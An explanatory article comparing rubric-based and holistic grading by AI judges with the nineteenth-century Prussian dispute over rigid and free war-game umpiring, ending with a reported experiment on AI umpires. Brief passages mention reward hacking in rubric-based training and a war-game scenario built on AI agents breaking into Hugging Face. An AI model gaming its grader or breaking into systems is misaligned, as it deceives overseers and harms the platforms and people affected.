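# Rubric-Bound and Holistic Judgment in AI Evaluators, and the Prussian Debate over Rigid and Free Kriegsspiel

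## What are rubric-bound and holistic judgment?

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares the outputs of other systems. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use AI judges to rank models on benchmarks and to train new models. In training, the judge's score serves as the reward that the new model learns to raise, and a judge used this way is a training judge. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026), a set of guidelines for such evaluations, attributes the popularity of AI judges to their strong agreement with human graders and their low cost at large scale. It also warns that because judges are easy to run, people are tempted to skip defining what they want to measure.

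In rubric-bound judgment, an AI judge decides each item on a written list of criteria, and a fixed rule turns those decisions into a score. In holistic judgment, it weighs the considerations itself and gives one overall verdict. Prussian army officers faced a similar choice in Kriegsspiel, a war game in which players moved troops on a map and an umpire ruled on the results. In the 1870s they disputed whether the umpire should make those rulings with tables and dice (rigid adjudication) or from military experience (free adjudication).

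Open-ended work needs a judge. A program can compare a sum with the right answer or run tests on code, but it cannot tell whether a legal memo gives sound advice. Experts can, but they take a long time. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to assess AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The lawyers spent 242 hours on the work, which the researchers value at about $48,500. Training needs far more grading than this. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on sets of about 20,000 medical or scientific questions and drew 16 answers to each question, so a single pass through one set leaves 320,000 answers to grade.

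### Four choices behind one label

Choosing between rubric-bound and holistic judgment involves at least four decisions: whether to write the criteria down, whether the judge marks each one separately, whether a formula or the judge combines the marks, and whether the judge may depart from the list when an answer is good or bad in a way that the list's author did not foresee.

In educational testing, where the term comes from, a rubric is a set of criteria with a description of each level of performance. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) apply this definition to AI judges in *Autorubric*. Their software accepts criteria with yes-or-no answers, ordered levels such as a five-point scale, or unordered categories. Most rubrics for AI judges rely on yes-or-no criteria.

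These rubrics can be very specific. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 finance and law questions, each with its own list of 10 to 30 criteria, and every criterion has a whole-number weight from −10 to +10. One question is about keeping a firm's liquidity ratio above the regulatory minimum during a market shock without a forced sale of assets. An answer earns 10 points for defining the ratio correctly and 7 for recommending secured borrowing that the firm has arranged in advance. It loses points for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

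Four common set-ups, from the most rule-bound to the least, combine the choices as follows.

| Set-up | Written criteria | Separate mark for each | Who combines | Room to depart from the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checklist with a formula | Yes | Yes | The formula | None, beyond interpreting each criterion |
| Rubric, then one overall score | Yes | No | The judge | Considerable: nothing ties the score to the list |
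| General instruction, one score | A few broad qualities | No | The judge | Wide |
| Bare preference | None | No | The judge | No criteria to depart from |

Gunjal and colleagues ran three of these set-ups with the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini. For the checklist, the judge marked each criterion separately and a formula combined the marks using fixed weights: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a listed pitfall. For the rubric with one overall score, the judge read the same criteria with their importance labels and then rated the whole answer from 1 to 10. For the general instruction, the judge gave a 1-to-10 rating without seeing the criteria. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a template for a typical prompt of this kind, in which the judge rates a response for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. For a bare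 preference, the judge is not given even those qualities to look for and only says which of two answers is better.

Written rules narrow a judge's discretion, but even the strictest checklist leaves some. One criterion in the liquidity rubric is worth 10 points and requires an answer to state all four listed steps. An answer that states only three earns none of those points, however good the three are. But the judge still has to decide whether a vague sentence about "moving payments around" counts as stating a step.

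"Holistic" has more than one meaning in this field. In schools, a holistic rubric is a written description of quality levels that the teacher uses to give one overall grade. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a forerunner of the rubric proper. It reserves "analytic" for rubrics that score several dimensions independently and "atomic" for rubrics that break quality into minimal yes-or-no statements. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) applies "holistic" to a judge that reads the whole rubric in one request and returns a verdict on every criterion. This is still rubric-bound judgment, because the judge never weighs the criteria against one another. The alternative, sending one criterion per request, is meant to avoid the halo effect, the tendency of a general impression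 to influence each separate mark, which psychologists have documented in human raters since 1920.

### Grading one answer or comparing two

A judge can grade one output on its own, which is called pointwise scoring, or say which of two outputs is better, which is called pairwise comparison. It can do either with or without a rubric. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses only pairwise judges and treats a rubric as an optional addition to the prompt. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review of research on legal grading, cites a test on US law exams in which a pairwise judge with a rubric did as well as a pointwise judge with the same rubric.

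A pairwise comparison shows which answer is better but not how good either one is, so the winner may still be poor. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) therefore links pairwise ranking to collecting preferences and pointwise scoring to tasks that need an absolute mark, such as giving feedback to students. Researchers can still turn many comparisons into a scale, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength *s* and sets the probability that answer *i* beats answer *j* at *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). An answer of strength 3 should then beat an answer of strength 1 three times in four. Researchers fit the model by finding the strengths that best explain the recorded wins and losses.

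Studies often vary both the use of a rubric and the choice between scoring and comparing, which makes their results harder to interpret. In JudgmentBench, lawyers either scored each answer by itself against a detailed rubric or picked the better of two answers without one. Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference they found. One concerns pairwise comparison, since people may discriminate more reliably between two things side by side than they rate one in isolation. The other concerns rubrics, since experienced lawyers may recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that they find hard to list in advance. The researchers say their design does not let them fully decide between the two.

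*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) separates the choices further. It tests judges on a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, such as "no commas", in four modes: one criterion per request, all criteria in one request, a single direct estimate of the fraction of criteria that the answer satisfies, and a pairwise comparison. The first three modes are all pointwise, so comparing them shows the effect of marking criteria separately without a change of format.

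### The weighted rubric score

For a fixed checklist, somebody has to choose the aggregation rule, the formula that combines the separate decisions into one score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common version. Credit the weight of every positive criterion that the answer meets. Credit the absolute weight of every negative criterion, that is, every listed fault, that the answer avoids. Then divide by the sum of all the absolute weights:

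score = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of faults avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

The result always lies between 0 and 1. For example, a rubric might have three positive criteria worth +5, +3 and +2 and one fault worth −4. An answer that meets the +5 and +2 criteria, misses the +3 criterion and avoids the fault earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 out of a possible 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14 points, so its score is 11/14, or about 0.79.

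Other benchmarks divide differently. PRBench's main score subtracts the weight of any faults and divides by the positive weights alone, which gives the same answer 7/10, or 0.70. PRBench also reports a rescaled score, for comparing categories of criteria, which gives the answer 11/14 again. The gap between PRBench's main score and the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues is wider at the bottom of the scale. A blank page meets no positive criterion and commits no fault, so it scores zero under PRBench's formula and 4/14, or 0.29, under that of Mahmoud and colleagues. A rubric score of 0.7 therefore means little without its formula, and two benchmarks' scores are not comparable just because both run from 0 to 1.

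### Agreement, kappa and rank correlation

The simplest way to compare two graders is percent agreement, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. It is misleadingly high when one verdict is much more common than the other, because the graders will often match by chance. Suppose two graders each pass 80 of 100 answers. They both pass 70, both fail 10 and split on the other 20, so their agreement is 80%. Two graders who each passed 80% of answers at random would agree on 68% on average, because they would both pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

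Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over luck the graders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the two judges above, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 ÷ 0.32 = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each judge had passed 50 answers and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa would have been 0.60.

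In the Autorubric tests, two AI judges marked research reports against the same criteria and agreed on 78.5% of the decisions, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53. Human experts had a similar kappa in PRBench. Two experts who marked the same answers had a kappa of 0.589, and the AI judge GPT-4.1 reached 0.605 with the experts. Even experts with a detailed rubric disagree fairly often about whether an answer meets a criterion.

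Where a criterion has ordered levels, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights a disagreement by the square of its size, so a miss by two levels counts four times as much as a miss by one. The comparison of decision models with language models as rubric judges shows why raw accuracy is inadequate here. On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies with human ratings, a predictor whose guess never varied with the reply matched the human label 60.0% of the time, while the three language models in the main test matched it between 39.2% and 54.6% of the time. The predictor's kappa on any single criterion would be zero, because its guess there is constant.

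Agreement among AI judges does not show that they agree with people. On those same replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 among four AI judges but 0.31 between the judges and the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels or unstated rating conventions among the human raters could explain part of such a gap.

Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the items, regardless of how high or low the scores are. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and, when there are no ties, equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value around 0. For example, if a judge ranks three answers but swaps the best two, the rank differences are 1, 1 and 0, so its correlation with the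 true order is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

A judge can rank conversations well even if its scores are inaccurate. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations in the Autorubric tests, the judge's scores were 0.17 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, yet their rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.81. That judge would be adequate for ranking but a bad choice for deciding which conversations reach a pass mark.

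### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how stable a score is. One measure of it is re-run noise, the share of verdicts a judge changes when it grades the same work again. Validity is how closely a score tracks the quality the grader wants to measure. A judge that gives every piece of work the same score is perfectly reliable, but its scores are not valid.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use that thermometer as an illustration and test seven AI judges for the same defect. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. The researchers then made small edits to each claim. Some edits changed only the wording or layout, without affecting the correct verdict. Others changed the substance, for example by widening a finding about one river basin to all basins or by deleting a "may", and human annotators determined which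 way the verdict should move. The researchers set the cut-off so that each judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of those edits, so a test of stability alone would have passed all seven. But they changed their verdict on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

Measuring a judge's validity requires an external standard, which is rarely available for open-ended work. Yang and colleagues point out that rubric scoring and preference are each a definition of quality, so neither can be used to determine whether the other is right. They created a standard by prompting a model to write every legal answer at three levels of quality, then checked which method recovered the intended order. Researchers more commonly use expert verdicts as the standard, which works only to the extent that the experts agree.

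## What did Prussian officers dispute about the rules of their war game?

Prussian officers disputed how far printed rules should bind the umpire who decided the outcome of an imagined fight. By the early 1870s the army had used tables and dice on and off for about fifty years. Jakob Meckel wanted to keep both but let the umpire choose how to apply them. Julius von Verdy du Vernois wanted to drop them, while other officers defended them, partly because good umpires were scarce.

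### How the game worked

Georg Leopold von Reisswitz built the first version of the game, which King Frederick William III backed in 1812. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019), a history of Prussian war games in the 1870s, describes a huge board made of terrain squares that players could rearrange. Two teams of officers sat in separate rooms. The umpire, usually a senior officer, told each team the general situation, its forces and its mission, and the teams handed in written orders every turn. Even these earliest rules left the umpire some discretion, because he could forbid unrealistic moves. After the game, everyone discussed the decisions.

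Reisswitz's son Georg Heinrich, an artillery lieutenant, published a much improved version in 1824. It replaced the board with a detailed topographical map and added dice and tables of combat results. Karl von Müffling, head of the general staff, saw a demonstration and called it "a school for war" rather than a game. According to *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019), Müffling obtained a royal order within a few weeks that every regiment should have a set and play regularly in winter.

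Under the 1824 rules, as Heinemann (2024) explains in *Kriegsspiel dice*, the map had a scale of 1:8,000, so a centimetre stood for 80 metres, and the umpires ruled on events in steps of two minutes. Players saw only the troops that their commander could have seen or heard about. Teammates could communicate only by written dispatch, and the umpires delayed each message for as long as a courier would have needed to deliver it.

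Close combat shows how the rules constrained the umpire. Reisswitz had designed five special dice, numbered I to V. Die I was for equal forces, and dice II to V were for a side that outnumbered its enemy by 3:2, 2:1, 3:1 and 4:1 respectively. Suppose a force attacks an enemy one third its size. The umpire starts with die IV, then applies the rules on terrain, type of troops and circumstances, which can move the attacker to a better or worse die. If they make its position three dice worse, the umpire rolls die I, which gives each side a 50% chance of winning. The roll determines the casualties and whether the loser falls back, retreats in disorder or flees. The beaten unit must move away from the enemy, and for a set time it can neither attack nor defend itself.

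An umpire working this way resembles an AI judge with a fixed checklist, except for the dice. A checklist gives the same marks the same score every time, but Reisswitz wanted identical attacks to end differently. One reason was that troops in real combat vary a great deal, because of their emotions and because they misjudge distances. He also wrote that a sensible commander prepares for both a good and a bad outcome. If results never varied, players would calculate the best approach and have no need to keep troops in reserve, which would turn the game into an exercise in arithmetic.

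Later editors corrected and simplified the tables. Reisswitz had based his casualty figures on tests at a shooting range, which made fire far too deadly, and a group of officers revised them in a supplement of 1828. The Berlin Kriegsspiel society raised the effect of infantry fire again in 1846. It also moved the results from the faces of the special dice to printed tables, so that umpires could use an ordinary die. Printing the casualty figures had spread the mistake to every game that followed the 1824 tables, but it also allowed other officers to find and correct it for everyone.

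Wilhelm von Tschischwitz published a shorter set of rules in 1862 and updated it three times by 1874. *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel* (Henning, 2021) lists Reisswitz's 1824 rules at 71 pages, the Berlin society's 1846 rules at 53 and Tschischwitz's first edition at 21. Thilo von Trotha, whose 1870 rules ran to 43 pages, kept the die for much the same reason as Reisswitz. He argued that a shaken or surprised unit sometimes beats a fresh one in war, so it had to have a chance of doing so in the game.

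For decades few officers had cared much about the game or its rules. In the 24th Infantry Regiment, Schuurman reports, the commander stored the game as a precious gift from the king, and play there ended for good after one session turned into a drunken brawl. Prussia's victories between 1864 and 1871 made many more officers want to play. A bibliography of 1908 lists no German publications about war games from the 1850s, 11 from the 1860s and 31 from the 1870s. Every game needed an umpire, so more play meant that more umpires were needed.

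### Meckel's complaints and his remedy

Meckel was a first lieutenant who had fought in the war against France. He set out his objections in *Studien über das Kriegsspiel* (1873), a study of 51 pages, and in a set of rules two years later. There were four main ones:

1. The rules stopped the umpire from using expertise. They were supposed to help him pass on his military views to the players, but they got in the way and made the job unattractive.
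2. No set of rules could do justice to the variety of real combat.
3. Calculating losses from tables slowed the game without making the results much more realistic.
4. The rules were so complicated that few officers would take the trouble to learn them.

Meckel also complained that uninterested or incapable officers often ran the games, which made play even more mechanical. This is hard to reconcile with his first objection. More discretion will improve the rulings if the typical umpire is an expert held back by the tables, but worsen them if he is incapable. The two complaints are consistent only if the rules themselves were driving capable officers away.

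The objections rested on the belief that war is a practical art. Meckel attributed this belief to his own generation and thought older textbooks had treated war as a theoretical science. He thought the umpire should be an artist too, "an officer with the gift of independent action and phantasy", in Schuurman's translation.

In Meckel's best-known example, three infantry platoons cross open ground under fire to attack two platoons in a strong position. If the attackers lose a third of their men on the way, the sides are equal in number, and under the traditional rules the attackers still have a good chance of winning. Meckel thought this absurd, because the attackers' morale would have suffered long before they had lost a third of their men. A young officer who learned from such results would acquire "a world of illusions" and lose heart when he met reality.

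The older rules took circumstances into account. Reisswitz's umpire could shift an attacker by several dice for terrain and other conditions, and Trotha had explicitly considered shaken troops. Meckel's stronger objection was that the traditional method settled the whole attack, from the first step to the final charge, with a single calculation. What happened to the attackers on the way could affect the odds only by reducing their numbers.

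Meckel's remedy was to divide the fight into rounds. After each round, the umpire picks a column in the results table based on the troops' physical condition and morale, and the die decides the result within that column. In the platoon example, the umpire might start the attackers in the column for "medium" odds, then move them to "small" as losses mount and to "smallest" as they falter. By the time they reach the defenders, they are very unlikely to win. Modern wargamers call this kind of adjudication semi-rigid, and some now try it with AI.

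Meckel wanted to keep chance in the game. He wrote in 1873 that the die represented accidents and influences on morale that the umpire could not see from the situation on the map. In principle, the umpire judged whatever the map did show.

The rules he published in 1875 show how much power this gave the umpire. One table covers two and a half minutes of fire by an infantry platoon, with five columns from "smallest" to "greatest" effect. To choose among them, the umpire would consider questions such as whether the platoon was rested, whether it was itself under fire and whether the enemy had surprised it. Schuurman gives the figures for fire at cavalry 400 to 500 metres away:

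| Roll of the die | Hits in the "smallest effect" column | Hits in the "greatest effect" column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60 |
| 6 | 20 | 120 |

An umpire's choice between the "smallest" and "greatest" columns mattered more than the die. Within the "smallest" column, the luckiest roll gives four times as many hits as the unluckiest, but moving to the "greatest" column multiplies the hits by 12 on a roll of 1 and by 6 on a roll of 6. Even the worst roll in the "greatest" column gives three times as many hits as the best roll in the "smallest". Still, no umpire could award fewer than 5 hits or more than 120, and the umpire had to choose a column before seeing the roll.

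Meckel's changes answered the first two complaints better than the others. Schuurman doubts that they made the game faster. The umpire had to stop after every round to weigh the situation, choose a column and roll, which was more work than making a single calculation. The rules were not quick to learn either, since the 1875 set ran to 62 pages, nearly three times the length of Tschischwitz's first edition.

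### Verdy's game without dice or tables

Verdy du Vernois headed the intelligence section of the General Staff, the army's central planning body, during the war with France, and later became minister of war. In *Beitrag zum Kriegsspiel* ("Contribution to the War Game", 1876), he blamed the technical side of the game for putting beginners off. Heinemann quotes him as saying that the novice could not find his way through the rules, the dice and the tables of losses. Verdy proposed leaving them out and letting the umpire decide. The subtitle of the French translation, Verdy du Vernois's *Essai de simplification du jeu de guerre* (1877), mentions an example of operations "without the aid of tables or dice".

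Verdy took the method from staff rides, exercises in which officers travelled over real ground and commanded imaginary troops. They gave written orders to an umpire, who decided each battle by his own judgment instead of fixed rules. But he was supposed to justify his decisions in the discussion afterwards. Verdy realised that the same procedure would work indoors with a staff map in place of the landscape.

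Much of the older game survived. Two teams still sat in separate rooms and received a general situation and a mission. Matches could serve as pieces. The players advanced their units until the umpire judged that the two sides could see each other, then played in turns. Verdy gave up fixed rules for the outcome of combat, but the umpire still measured marches with a rod and ruler, which required no expertise.

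Verdy teaches umpiring through worked cases instead of a list of instructions. His book follows one imaginary game, set near Leipzig, from start to finish. A stronger western division has pushed an eastern one back to the city. The eastern side sends out two battalions of infantry, two squadrons of cavalry and a battery of guns to protect its flank and scout a town the enemy has occupied. Verdy describes each move and each decision by the umpire, then comments on them, often explaining what a commander should have done instead.

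Under the old rules, a player who doubted the umpire's ruling could check it against the table. Verdy's game instead required the umpire to give reasons. The player could only judge whether they were convincing, and he heard them after the game, too late to affect play. For training, though, the reasons were more useful than a number from a table. An officer who heard that an attack had failed because the infantry went in before the guns were ready would know what to do differently.

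Verdy did not think the idea was very new. His own war-game club had made similar changes nearly 20 years earlier, and Trotha remarked in a review that the free game essentially matched established practice. Meckel had observed in 1875 that players of the old game were already "emancipating themselves from the rules". Meckel and Verdy were not opponents, and Meckel wrote in his preface that he had developed his own rules at Verdy's request. Verdy's version became known as the free war game (*freies Kriegsspiel*), and Reisswitz's and Meckel's versions as the rigid war game (*strenges Kriegsspiel*).

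### The case for keeping the rules

Free play needed very good umpires. According to Schuurman, Meckel and Julius Naumann, who published his own rules in 1877, thought free play might suit the General Staff, while regimental officers might be better off with the rigid game. The staff had highly trained officers to act as umpires, whereas a regiment had to use whoever was available. Meckel expected the need for detailed rules to shrink as more officers learned to lead a game.

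According to Heinemann's summary, Naumann also argued that players would see an umpire's discretionary rulings as biased, which could harm the game or the people in it. A die reduces that risk because nobody can accuse it of favouritism. This concern applies even when the umpire is right, since a sound ruling is of little use in training if the players do not accept it. Umpires with little or no combat experience also lacked the credibility to decide battles on their own authority.

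The US Naval Postgraduate School's history page, *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*, describes two difficulties that free play later ran into. It worked well while the umpires were veterans of the recent wars, because players rarely challenged them, but their successors lacked the same credibility. And when a player outranked the umpire, the umpire might feel obliged to give way. The page cites no sources for this, but the risk is plausible in an army, and a printed table would have given a junior umpire a rule to cite.

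The shortage of good umpires became an argument for both sides. Verdy reported that attempts to play often collapsed, and that the usual explanation was "We have no one here who knows how to conduct the game properly." He concluded that the rules were too difficult. The Spectator's *Kriegsspiel* (1884), a British review of the English translation, quoted the same remark as evidence that good umpires were scarce even in the German army. The reviewer thought that the value of the game depended almost entirely on the umpire, and that a good one was "probably as rare as a good commander". Both may have been right, because dropping the tables makes an umpire's job easier to learn but harder to do well.

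Free play also makes chance harder to handle. Reisswitz wanted players to prepare for bad luck, but they don't need to if the umpire always rules for the more likely outcome, because a commander with a clear advantage can then count on winning. A skilled umpire can introduce setbacks on purpose, but the losing player may then suspect the kind of bias that Naumann described.

Shared training also gave the German army a source of consistency other than rules. In the same years, the army was developing mission tactics (*Auftragstaktik*), under which a commander set the goal and left subordinates to choose the means. Schuurman argues that free play suited this doctrine. But many officers acting on their own judgment could leave an army uncoordinated, as some commanders had shown in 1870, so the army tried to teach them a common way of thinking through staff rides, manoeuvres and war games. Umpires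 with the same training would probably have ruled alike more often than umpires without it. Free adjudication may therefore have worked on the General Staff partly because its officers already shared standards and didn't need to write them down.

### Did players exploit the rules?

The Naval Postgraduate School also gives a different reason for the rise of free play. It says that the game became increasingly competitive, and that many players began to "use (and abuse)" the rules to win instead of studying military problems. The page again gives no source, but if the account is right, Prussian officers had met an early form of reward hacking, in which a player raises the measured result without showing the skill it is meant to reflect.

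Reisswitz warned in 1824 that players would calculate their way to the best move if results never varied, and he saw dice as a protection against this. Trotha, who also defended dice, wrote in 1870 that the main purpose of the game was to exercise the mind rather than to exploit the dice mathematically. As Heinemann quotes them, both men describe a temptation to calculate, but neither reports that officers were giving in to it.

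If Meckel had seen much abuse of the rules, mentioning it would have strengthened his case. The complaints Schuurman reports are about slow, artificial and mindless play, and about umpires who could not use what they knew. When Meckel wrote of players freeing themselves from the rules, he meant that they had bent inflexible rules to their liking, and he thought the game had survived in spite of its rules. The modern account instead describes players who hid behind the rules.

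His platoon example shows that the rules could be exploited. An officer who knew them could send three platoons across open ground against two entrenched ones and expect a fair chance of success, which a real attack would not have had. Officers also had some incentive to do this, at least later, since Schuurman notes that in the decades after the 1870s a poor performance in a war game could ruin an officer's career. But Meckel worried that an honest young officer would believe the result. The fear of exploitation dates from the nineteenth century, while the claim that many players exploited the rules looks like a later addition, for which Schuurman, Henning and Heinemann offer no contemporary evidence.

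### Which method won?

Historians disagree about what happened next. Schuurman, relying on a 1959 survey by John Young, says that Verdy's game was a huge success and that most later German war games were free, although some officers kept playing the rigid kind. Other armies also adopted the free game. The American officer Farrand Sayre recommended it, arguing that the Germans had found the rigid version "too great a strain upon the patience" and that Americans were less patient than Germans.

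Henning examined 18 surviving Prussian rulesets from 1824 to 1903 and found that dice remained central. Sixteen use them. Friedrich Immanuel's rules of 1903 leave the choice to the umpire, though he thought dice unnecessary. Only a version of Meckel's rules that Fritz von Eynatten published the same year has none. Henning suggests that historians may have overestimated the change because Meckel mentions dice so rarely. Meckel referred readers to earlier rule books for the details, so someone skimming his text could easily think he had abandoned dice, but he stressed their importance several times.

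The total of 16 out of 18 makes the survival of dice look more secure than it was, because most of the rulesets are older than Verdy's book. Splitting Henning's list at 1876 gives a different impression:

| Published | Rulesets | Use dice | Leave dice to the umpire | No dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1824–1875 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 1877–1903 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Five rulesets are too few to establish a trend, and rule books are a poor guide to how common free play was, because officers who played without rules had no need to publish any. Henning's collection also omits Verdy's book and contains no ruleset published between 1881 and 1901, although the bibliography that Schuurman uses lists 11 publications about war games from the 1890s alone. That gap in dates would make equal sense if many officers had stopped using detailed rules or if they were content with the ones they had.

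The two accounts are compatible up to a point, since Schuurman's claim is about games and Henning's is about books. Heinemann rejects a stronger claim, which Schuurman does not make, that free play entirely replaced the rigid kind, and blames a 1908 polemic by Constantin von Altrock for spreading it. The evidence best supports a mixture in which free play spread widely, especially among staff officers, while authors continued to print rules with dice for others. Even that distinction was loose in practice, since Verdy's club had relaxed the rules long before he published. In 1884, the Spectator's reviewer described a game in which a die still settled fights between roughly equal forces and the tables of losses were optional.

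The popularity of free war games does not show that their umpires ruled more accurately. The German and Russian general staffs both used free games to rehearse a campaign like the one they fought in East Prussia in 1914, and drew similar conclusions. Some historians partly credit the German victory at Tannenberg to these games, arguing that the Germans acted on the lessons and the Russians did not. Because both sides used free games, the battle cannot show whether tables would have worked better. Schuurman, Henning and Heinemann describe no trial in which umpires ruled on the same engagement by both methods and compared the results with a real battle.

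## What happens when war-game methods of judging are given to AI judges?

AI judges contradict themselves more often when they have more freedom. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had AI judges rule twice on the same 378 moves from a set of war games. The second run changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when the judges started from a rulebook's figure and adjusted it, and 14% to 16% when they chose the figure themselves. Epstein found no earlier study that compared these methods, and the experiment does not show which rulings were right. Military schools have also begun to use language models to help human umpires, who still have to correct the models.

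### From umpiring to grading

Epstein takes the names of the methods from the US Naval War College's handbook for war gamers. Rigid and free adjudication mean much the same there as in the Prussian debate. The rigid method reduces the umpire's bias but makes the game less flexible. Semi-rigid adjudication lets the lead umpire change or overrule the result the rules produce. Meckel's rules of 1875 gave the umpire less power, because he had to choose a column before the roll and then accept the number in the table.

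Each method has a counterpart in grading:

| War game | AI grading | Who settles the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Fixed scoring rule | The rules |
| Semi-rigid | Rubric that the judge may adjust, with a stated reason | The rules, then the judge |
| Free | Holistic grading | The judge |
| Panel | Jury of AI judges | A formula that combines several judges' views |

Epstein places the common set-up for rubric evaluations, in which the judge reads a rubric and then chooses a score, closer to free adjudication than to rigid. Judging with a fixed checklist also only loosely matches Epstein's rigid method, which uses a formula and no judge, so its re-run noise is zero by definition. An AI judge with a checklist still has to decide whether the work meets each criterion, and it may decide differently next time.

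### How the experiment worked

The moves came from an exercise about a real event in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each game had seven roles, including the AI lab, outside investigators and a regulator, and six turns, each covering a month. Scripts supplied all the moves. Nine games of 42 moves each covered every combination of three standards of evidence and three sequences of die rolls.

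For each move, the player stated the chance of success and listed arguments for and against it. The umpire turned these into a target number and a bonus or penalty. The move succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die, adjusted by the bonus or penalty, reached the target.

Under the rigid method, the target was (100 − the player's stated percentage) ÷ 5 + 1, rounded to a whole number. A stated chance of 60% gives a target of 9, which a 20-sided die meets or beats on 12 of its faces, so the formula reproduces the player's estimate. Each argument in favour then added a point and each argument against subtracted one, up to three points either way, with a further adjustment for the player's resources. Each point changes the chance of success by about five percentage points.

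Under the semi-rigid method, an AI judge started from those figures and could adjust them within limits if it gave a reason. Under the free method, the judge set the target from its own view of the move and treated the player's estimate as one more claim. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each ruled alone under both methods. They also formed a panel with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6. All four judges on the panel followed the free instructions, and the median of their implied odds became the ruling.

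Epstein replayed every move with its original die roll, so any change in the outcome came from the umpire. In one case, a player gave a move a 60% chance and rolled 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and a bonus of 2, so the total of 12 succeeded. Gemini, ruling freely, set a target of 12 with no bonus, so the same roll failed. Epstein also kept the script fixed. If players had reacted to a new ruling, they would have made different moves afterward, and nobody could have traced a later change back to its cause.

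The design differs from the Prussian methods in two ways. The free judges still used a die, which Verdy had dropped, so they had discretion over the odds but not over the result. The rigid formula started from the player's own estimate, whereas a Prussian table rested on data about weapons, however faulty, so a player who exaggerated would have received better odds. The free judges were much harder to influence in this way. The correlation between stated chance and target was −1.00 under the rigid method, where the target follows directly from the claim, but between −0.14 and −0.41 for the free judges.

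### How often the judges contradicted themselves

Epstein ran each judge again on the same moves and rolls, and counted the outcomes that changed:

| Judge | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Epstein expected the direction of this result, since a judge that starts from a given number should vary less than one that starts from nothing. The experiment estimated the size of the effect at 13.0 percentage points for Opus and 7.4 for Gemini. Neither judge changed more outcomes under the semi-rigid method than under the free one in any of the nine games.

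Opus was more stable than Gemini, although it kept the rulebook's target in only 16.4% of its semi-rigid rulings and Gemini did so in 92.9%. The judges therefore did not become stable merely by copying the rulebook. Opus's adjustments must have been either small or much the same each time.

Because a die decides each outcome, a change in the judge's estimate of a move's chances changes the outcome only if the roll falls between the old threshold and the new one. A shift of five percentage points therefore changes about one outcome in 20, and re-run noise of 15% suggests that a free judge's estimates shifted by about 15 points on average. Without a die, the same shift could change more verdicts or fewer, depending on how many pieces of work are close to the pass mark.

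Replacing the judge changed outcomes only slightly more often than re-run noise would. Under the free method, Opus and Gemini gave different outcomes for 17.5% of moves. Two judges with identical views would still have differed on about 14.7%, the average of the pair's own re-run noise, so the gap is about three points. Under the semi-rigid method the figures were 7.7% and 4.4%, a similar gap. Nine games are too few to confirm that either gap is real. Epstein concludes that evaluators should choose the method before they choose the judge. That advice fits these two judges, both among the strongest systems available in September 2026, but it may not hold when one candidate is much weaker.

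The judges gave no useful warning of which rulings were unreliable. Panel members could answer "not sure", as participants in some human games can, but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 0.56 out of 1. Epstein had also predicted that the panel would depart from the rulebook more often on moves where its members disagreed widely, but the correlation was only 0.02.

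### How 40 rulings can change while the total hardly moves

The rulebook passed 271 of the 378 moves and the panel passed 279, a difference of eight. But the panel had changed 40 outcomes, because it turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The other umpires' changes also partly cancelled out:

| Umpire | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures | Net change |
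|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 24 | 16 | +8 |
| Free, Opus 5 | 28 | 19 | +9 |
| Free, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 32 | −20 |
| Semi-rigid, Opus 5 | 3 | 16 | −13 |
| Semi-rigid, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 5 | +8 |

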